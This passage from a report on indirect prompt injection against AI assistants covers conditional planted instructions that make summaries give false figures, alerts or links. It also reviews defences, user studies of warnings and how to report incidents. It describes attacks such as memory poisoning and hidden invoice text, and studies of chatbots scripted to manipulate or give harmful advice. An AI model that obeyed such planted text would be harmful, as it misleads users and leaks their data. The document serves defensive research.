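Most other defences do badly against false content too. Geng and colleagues tested eight of them against unconditional attacks that planted false answers to the user's question. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time with no defence, 82% with PromptArmor, 81% with PIGuard, 58% with the specially trained model and 44% with DataSentinel. The only defence that brought the rate close to zero also flagged so much harmless text that utility fell to zero.

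### Checking the output with the real request

A monitor that receives both the user's request and the proposed action or answer could cover some of the cases that limits on actions don't. Wang and colleagues' AgentWatcher runs when the assistant is about to act. It identifies the passages that most influenced the model by using attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the context affects each new word. It then passes those passages to a second model, along with the request, the proposed action and a list of written rules.

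By this stage, the condition has either been met or not, so the monitor does not need to simulate a reader. It also searches everything the assistant has retrieved so far in the conversation, which should help with instructions that take effect only in a later reply. The rules can cover content as well as actions. For example, a rule could classify as an injection any text meant to get a product promoted in an outgoing email.

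AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 22% to 1% or less, while utility on tasks without an attack fell only from 73% to 71%. When a small model summarised long government reports, AgentWatcher cut the success rate of plain planted instructions from 86% to 6%. These tests used general collections of attacks, so they don't show how well the monitor handles conditional instructions. A false statement that contains no instruction could still get past it.

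Every check of this kind adds at least one model run to each action. A company could reserve the check for requests where a wrong answer would be harmful, such as those about payments. An attacker could avoid it by targeting other topics, but these would be ones the company considers less important.

### Which combinations the tests leave out

Chang and colleagues also used their nine properties to look for gaps in the nine collections of test attacks, most of which concentrate on unconditional instructions. Each property has two categories, such as conditional and unconditional, or visible and hidden. There are 36 ways to pair two different properties and four combinations of categories for each pair, which gives

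36 × 4 = 144 combinations

Of these, 19 (13%) did not appear in any of the nine collections. The gaps were mostly among the less common categories, where 15 of the 36 possible pairs (42%) were missing. Conditional attacks came mainly from collections built to study them, and these can be small. For example, the researchers had only five distinct planted texts to label from the Trojan Hippo memory attacks.

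Covering all 144 pairs would still leave many attacks untested, because nine properties with two categories each allow 512 complete combinations. A pair also counts as covered if it appears even once, so a covered pair may have barely been tested. The number of attacks in a collection doesn't show how thorough it is either. One of the nine collections contains 208,095 texts from a public competition, all written for just four scenarios.

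### The 40-case experiment

Chang and colleagues tested whether filling some of these gaps would change the results. They had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rewrite 40 failed attacks to be conditional, on-topic and limited to content. The originals were one randomly picked attack for each of AgentDojo's 40 office tasks. An automatic check accepted 35 of the rewritten cases at the first attempt and the other five within three.

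The assistant used GPT-5.6 Luna. The original attacks also failed with each defence in place. The table shows the results for the rewritten cases, with Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a small sample.

| Defence | Successful attacks (of 40) | Attack success rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 17.5% | 9% to 32% |
| MELON | 8 | 20% | 10% to 35% |
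| DeBERTa, a small text classifier | 3 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |
| PromptArmor | 3 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |
| CaMeL | 1 | 2.5% | 0.4% to 13% |

The intervals are wide, and most of them overlap. MELON did not make the assistant meaningfully less safe, since the difference is a single case. Its failure to help is expected given its design, because the attacks had conditions that a neutral task might not meet and aimed to change content that MELON does not compare.

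The defences differ more clearly in utility. The assistant completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with DeBERTa and 27.5% with CaMeL. CaMeL's low attack rate may be partly due to its low utility, because an assistant that fails at nearly three-quarters of its tasks has fewer chances to pass on a false detail. The low attack rate is therefore not good evidence that CaMeL keeps answers accurate.

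It is unknown how much the condition itself contributed, because the rewriting also changed the attack's topic and effect, and could change the user's task and the test for success. Chang and colleagues call the shifts descriptive and do not attribute them to the changed categories.

The pattern was similar with two older models. The rewritten attacks succeeded 25% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B and 45% against GPT-4o mini, compared with 5% and 0% for the originals. CaMeL reduced the rewritten attacks' success rates to 2.5% for Llama and 5% for GPT-4o mini, but utility was only 25% and 32.5%. PromptArmor reduced them to 5% and 12.5%, with utility of 35% and 75%. Llama completed only 35% of the tasks without a defence, so PromptArmor did not reduce its utility.

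Chang and colleagues also tested the specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The rewritten attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary version. This is a difference of three cases in 40, which could easily be chance.

Szczepaniak and colleagues provide better evidence about the condition itself, because they kept the goal, document and task the same and changed only whether the instruction was conditional. Across seven models, an average of 16.5% of the conditional instructions succeeded, compared with 2.4% of the immediate ones. The user sent the same two messages in both versions, and no immediate instruction succeeded after the second message.

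However, every condition also introduced a delay, which may explain the difference. To separate the effect of the condition from that of the delay, researchers would need to test the same planted claim with and without a named reader, on people who match the name and people who do not.

### What vendors use today

Companies that sell assistants combine several of these methods. Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

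Microsoft's probabilistic defences include Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model distinguish it from the user's request. The application can put random markers around the text, insert a symbol between its words or encode all of it, and the system instructions tell the model not to follow anything in the marked text. Prompt Shields, another of these defences, is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages and regularly updated. Making an injected instruction conditional does not disable either defence. But Prompt Shields could miss unfamiliar wording, as the published classifiers did, and the model may still follow instructions in marked text.

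The deterministic defences limit what planted instructions can do. An administrator can label sensitive files so that Copilot will not summarise them, and Microsoft blocks some known ways of leaking data, such as images whose addresses carry private information. Blocking such an image works whether the planted text triggers only for the chief executive or for anyone. Microsoft also asks the user to approve some actions, which depends on the user noticing what is wrong.

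Microsoft writes that reliably detecting every indirect injection is still an open research problem, so it designs its products on the assumption that some will get through. Blocking the last step of an attack can still prevent data theft when an injection is missed. This defence doesn't work against a false summary, because the last step is showing the user the answer, and an assistant that blocked its answers would be useless.

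## What can warnings, interface design and user habits do?

If a false summary gets past the automatic defences, only the user can catch it. In 2024, the main help Microsoft 365 Copilot gave users was the note "AI generated content may be incorrect" at the bottom of its answers. Writing on Embrace The Red, Rehberger interpreted this note as covering both ordinary mistakes and answers controlled by an attacker, but he thought most users probably didn't know that an attacker could control an answer.

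Someone who reads the notice as a warning about mistakes might double-check a surprising figure. They would have less reason to doubt a security alert, because a model that misreads an email doesn't usually invent a support line. The notice also doesn't help anyone decide which answer to check, because it appears whether or not an answer is suspicious. An employee targeted by a conditional instruction sees the same words as the colleagues the instruction excludes.

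### Warnings about a particular answer

Gemini gives more specific warnings when it finds malicious content in the emails or documents it is summarising. According to Google, the user sees "Some content was excluded for security reasons" if Gemini leaves out only some of them, and "A security risk was identified and blocked" if all of them are suspicious or the conversation contains an attack.

These notices may also help against conditional instructions, because a classifier can flag an email no matter who asks for the summary. If a warehouse worker gets a notice about a company-wide email, payroll staff have reason to be careful with it too. But the notice's wording does not identify the email, so someone who asked for a summary of 20 messages would have to work out which one was missing. An answer without a notice may still be false, because the classifiers can miss an attack.

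OpenAI also labels some features "Elevated Risk", such as the setting that lets its coding assistant, Codex, use the internet (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). The label can help someone decide whether to turn the feature on, but it doesn't help them judge a particular answer, because it stays the same whatever the assistant has read.

### Links, images and Lockdown Mode

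When Gemini finds an unsafe link in a summary, it replaces the link with the words "suspicious link removed". This check is based on Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, so a newly created phishing site might get through. Gemini also doesn't display images from outside addresses.

Before its agent automatically opens a web address, OpenAI checks whether that exact address appears in an independent index of public pages. If it doesn't, the agent may try another site, or the user may see a warning before the page opens. This should work well against data theft, because an address containing one person's private information is unlikely to be in a public index. It is probably weaker against phishing, since a fake login page could be in the index.

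Rehberger recommends a stricter approach: developers should assume that an attacker controls the output and not display working links or images. Users would then have to copy an address to open it, which would give them a chance to read it first. This would also make legitimate links less convenient, and it wouldn't stop a false alert that gives a phone number.

People who handle sensitive information can turn on an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts its outside connections. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, turns off agent mode and may stop ChatGPT from displaying images in ordinary answers. These restrictions would probably have blocked the QR codes and tracking images that Permiso planted through web pages, but not the text of its false alerts. OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause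 an incorrect answer. The setting also leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged, so it protects mainly against data theft and does little to stop misinformation.

### Labels that show where a statement came from

Trust transfer depends on the user mistaking an attacker's words for the assistant's. A label such as "from an email sent by an outside address" beside a password warning could therefore undo much of the effect. Software outside the model should attach the label, because planted text might otherwise cause the model to omit or change it.

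A source label is less useful when a detail is false. If hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant report a total of $50, the label "from the invoice" is accurate but doesn't show that the total is wrong. A link to the exact passage would be better, since the user could see that the visible invoice gives the total as $500. But links wouldn't reveal omissions, such as a late fee left out of the summary.

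Keeping the assistant's answers separate from the company's own security notices would also help. In one of Rehberger's demonstrations, a Word document made Copilot call itself "Microsoft Defender for Copirate", a name that imitates Microsoft's security software. If genuine notices always appeared in a banner that the model could not write in, users could learn to distrust any alert inside an answer. Google's 2025 illustration of a blocked summary shows a yellow banner with a link to a help page. Such a banner would protect people from imitations only if they knew that genuine notices always look like this.

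### Confirmation before an action

Gemini lists the calendar events it is about to delete and asks the user to confirm. OpenAI says ChatGPT's agent similarly pauses before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. Microsoft also asks users to approve some actions.

Asking the user to confirm an action works whatever condition the attacker used, because the user sees what the assistant is about to do. But the user still has to notice what is wrong, and could easily approve a payment of 51.0 instead of 50.0. A summary usually involves no action to confirm.

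Asking for confirmation in the chat may also give the attacker an opportunity. In Rehberger's attack on Copilot's memory, the injected instruction took effect when the user answered yes or no. A button outside the conversation would be safer, as long as the application does not pass the click to the model as a message.

### How many people notice an attack

The best direct evidence comes from *Are You Sure?* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026). They gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an AI agent, such as choosing a candidate or answering email. Each person did three of nine tasks, all of which contained an attack. Five of the attacks were indirect prompt injection. The others used poisoned documents, information leaking between tasks, a malicious email that altered the agent's stored state, and a tampered tool.

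Participants saw one of three warnings. They noticed something unusual in 8.6% of cases with a disclaimer shown once at the start, 20% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious. These figures include people who were unsure, and only 2.7% of users correctly identified the attack.

The comparison between warnings is less certain than the low overall rate. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. With three tasks per person, the percentages in the tables match 47 of 549 tasks, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180. On those numbers, both stronger warnings did better than the disclaimer, but the difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance.

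The alert's effect also seemed to depend on how easily people could check the result.

| Task | Researchers' label for the attack | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a cover letter | Indirect prompt injection | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer a question from web sources | Indirect prompt injection | 9.8% | 50% |
| Review and answer email | State manipulation | 9.3% | 15% |
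| Choose transport for a trip | Supply chain attack | 7.9% | 15% |

Users can easily spot a strange sentence in a cover letter, but they have to look elsewhere to check a travel price. A plausible false total in a summary is more like the travel price, which suggests that an alert alone would not expose most of these errors. The alert would also need to point to the invoice line that the user should check. The figures for the alert probably come from only about 20 people per task, so they are rough.

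Warnings could also reassure people. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the reminders or alerts, and one IT professional said a warning had improved "my overall sense of safety". If users expect a warning whenever something is wrong, they may check an answer less carefully when none appears.

Li and colleagues found that, in the two groups with stronger warnings, over 90% of people who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers suggest using simulated attacks as training. This is reasonable, but the study measured people's intentions and did not test whether they noticed a later attack.

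### Changing what people do without making them notice

People may resist manipulation even when they don't identify it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate users at ten points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. The study tested whether alerts help while someone is using an assistant, although the manipulation did not involve prompt injection.

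The alerts came from a cartoon dog beside the chat, which barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to think again. People who could dismiss the alerts followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people who had no alerts. In one case, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without alerts chose the promoted hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts.

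Requiring a written reply to each alert did not clearly help. People in that group followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from either of the other two rates. People briefed before the conversation followed around 60%, but the differences from the group without alerts were not statistically significant either.

None of the alerts or briefings significantly increased the number of manipulative messages that people flagged, and 80% of participants never flagged one. A company that judged its warnings only by user reports would have missed their effect. A low number of staff reports is also weak evidence that a company has had few attacks.

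The alerts relied on software to detect the manipulation, and it made mistakes. In the group with dismissable alerts, the dog barked about 4 times on average during the 18 messages that had no scripted manipulation. The software also read only the conversation, so it might detect one-sided praise for a hotel, but it couldn't tell that an invoice total was wrong without reading the invoice.

The closest evidence on labels is a shopping experiment described by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, and fewer than one in four participants noticed that it was steering them. A label marking an email as external might work better on a security alert, because it would directly contradict the claim that the alert comes from Microsoft or Google, but the experiment did not test this.

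### Distrusting the assistant is not enough

People sometimes follow advice they doubt. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people, none of them cybersecurity professionals, to set up security on a Windows laptop with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks and harmful advice for the last two, such as choosing a very short password or turning off the screen lock.

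Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Yet the researchers counted more cases of distrust (17) than trust (11) in response to the bad advice. One participant opened the firewall as instructed despite having "little confidence" that the instructions were correct. People were better at rejecting bad advice about subjects they already understood, such as screen locks.

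The researchers had trained the model to give bad advice, so this was not prompt injection. The participants also had no internet access, which made the advice harder to check. The study was small, but it suggests that a general warning to distrust AI doesn't much help someone who doesn't know the right answer and has no easy way to find it.

A larger experiment found that summaries influenced people who preferred other sources. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people whether they would buy each of four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Participants read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, in either order, and rated the product at each stage.

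The researchers rewrote real summaries to be clearly positive or negative. These summaries moved people's ratings in the same direction by an average of about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and had much more influence when they came before the reviews.

Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary. In about 28% of cases, they did so even though the summary had changed their rating more, underestimating its effect on them.

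*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in 2,004 US adults. Participants saw a page of search results about one of four health topics, such as raw milk, with or without an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes towards their position by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, even though all their information was already in the results.

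This is weaker evidence about sceptics, because several effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. Summaries stressing benefits had a clear effect on attitudes only among people whose trust was above about 3.4 out of 6. For summaries stressing harms, the effect on attitudes did not vary clearly with trust.

Both experiments used deliberately one-sided summaries, and neither involved prompt injection. The experiments are relevant because a planted instruction can make an assistant produce the same kind of summary, which the user usually sees before the original.

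### Reading the original and checking alerts elsewhere

Reading the original is a good defence against conditional instructions, because the visible invoice shows the finance director the same total as everyone else. Wang and colleagues also found that reviews could overturn the first impression a summary created. But they showed everyone the reviews, while a real user has to choose to open the document. They cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it.

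Nobody will read everything in full, so it makes sense to check the details where a mistake would do serious harm, such as amounts, dates, account numbers and cancellation terms. To catch omissions, users have to look for what should be there. For example, someone about to sign a contract could search the original for "notice" or "fee", regardless of what the summary includes.

Reading the original document shows whether the assistant's summary is faithful, but the original may itself be false. A fraudulent invoice can openly give the attacker's bank details, and an accurate summary will repeat them. The company therefore needs to check new payment details with the supplier, using a phone number it already has.

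A user who sees a password warning in an email summary should ignore its link and phone number and open the account's security page from a bookmark or by typing the address. This works whether or not a conditional instruction produced the alert, because the check doesn't involve the assistant. Google advises people to avoid links from untrustworthy sources, but that advice is harder to apply when the link seems to come from Gemini. A simpler rule is to treat every link in a summary as if the sender of the email had written it.

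OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* recommends giving an agent specific instructions and only the access it needs. A broad request such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it much easier for hidden instructions to mislead the agent. But a narrow request offers little protection if the attacker's instructions take effect when the user asks for a summary, since that request is already narrow.

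### Comparing with a colleague

If a planted instruction targets payroll employees, a colleague in another department will usually get a normal summary, so a payroll employee can infer almost nothing about their own summary from the colleague's.

Comparing specific facts is more useful, although ordinary model variation also produces differences. How much a comparison should change the employee's mind depends on how much more likely the result is if there was an attack:

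odds of an attack afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result, if attack) / P(result, if no attack)

In this invented example, one email in 1,000 contains an instruction aimed at the employee. It works on the employee 60% of the time and on the colleague 1% of the time. Without an attack, two summaries give different figures 2% of the time and leave out different details 50% of the time.

| Result of the comparison | Chance if there is an attack | Chance if there is no attack | Chance of an attack afterwards |
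|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague sees nothing false | 99% | 100% | About 0.1% |
| The summaries give different figures | About 61% | 2% | About 3% |
| The summaries leave out different details | About 80% | 50% | About 0.2% |

A difference in figures makes an attack about 30 times more likely than before, yet 97% of such differences would still have innocent causes. That justifies opening the original, but not accusing the sender. Differences in what is left out are much weaker evidence because they are so common.

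Matching figures are not conclusive either. They make an attack on only one of the two people less likely, but an unconditional instruction could give both people the same false figure.

Asking the same assistant again has similar limits. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time with the same request. If attempts were independent, three in a row would all look normal about one time in eight. The second attempt should at least be in a new conversation, since the planted text may still be in the context of the first. Even then, a false entry in the assistant's memory could affect both conversations.

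### What to keep when reporting an incident

An investigator may be unable to reproduce a conditional attack without knowing who asked the assistant, what they asked and when. The evidence is therefore worth saving before the user closes the conversation or deletes the email.

| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The account, including the user's name and job title | The condition may depend on who the user is |
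| The exact request and the earlier messages | A different wording may not meet the condition, or an earlier reply may have met it |
| The time, and the application used | The condition may depend on the date, and versions of the same assistant can behave differently |
| The original email or document | Its underlying text may contain instructions that are invisible on screen |
| The assistant's full answer | The assistant may not produce it again |

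The original should be a saved copy of the complete email, or the document file itself. A screenshot won't contain hidden text, and pasting the visible words into a new message may lose it. If the user forwards the email normally, the investigator's assistant might read the planted instruction, so attaching the saved copy with a clear warning is safer.

If the assistant has shown a notice such as "Memory updated", the user should copy the saved memory before deleting it. Copilot's audit log may not record the change, so that copy might be the only evidence. Administrators of some ChatGPT business and education accounts can look up records of app activity, but people using personal accounts have to save their own.

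Google has separate ways to report a phishing email, a malicious document and an unsafe answer from Gemini. When a summary has been manipulated, both the source and the answer are worth reporting, because the email may look harmless by itself and the false answer may look like an ordinary mistake to someone who hasn't seen the email.

The security team should read the underlying text first. If it is unclear, they can repeat the request with the user's profile in a copy of the account that cannot send messages or make payments. They can change one detail at a time, such as the job title, and repeat each version several times. If the false deadline appears in 12 of 20 attempts with "payroll" in the profile and in none of 20 without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company can then warn the rest of the payroll department, including people whose own summaries looked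 normal.
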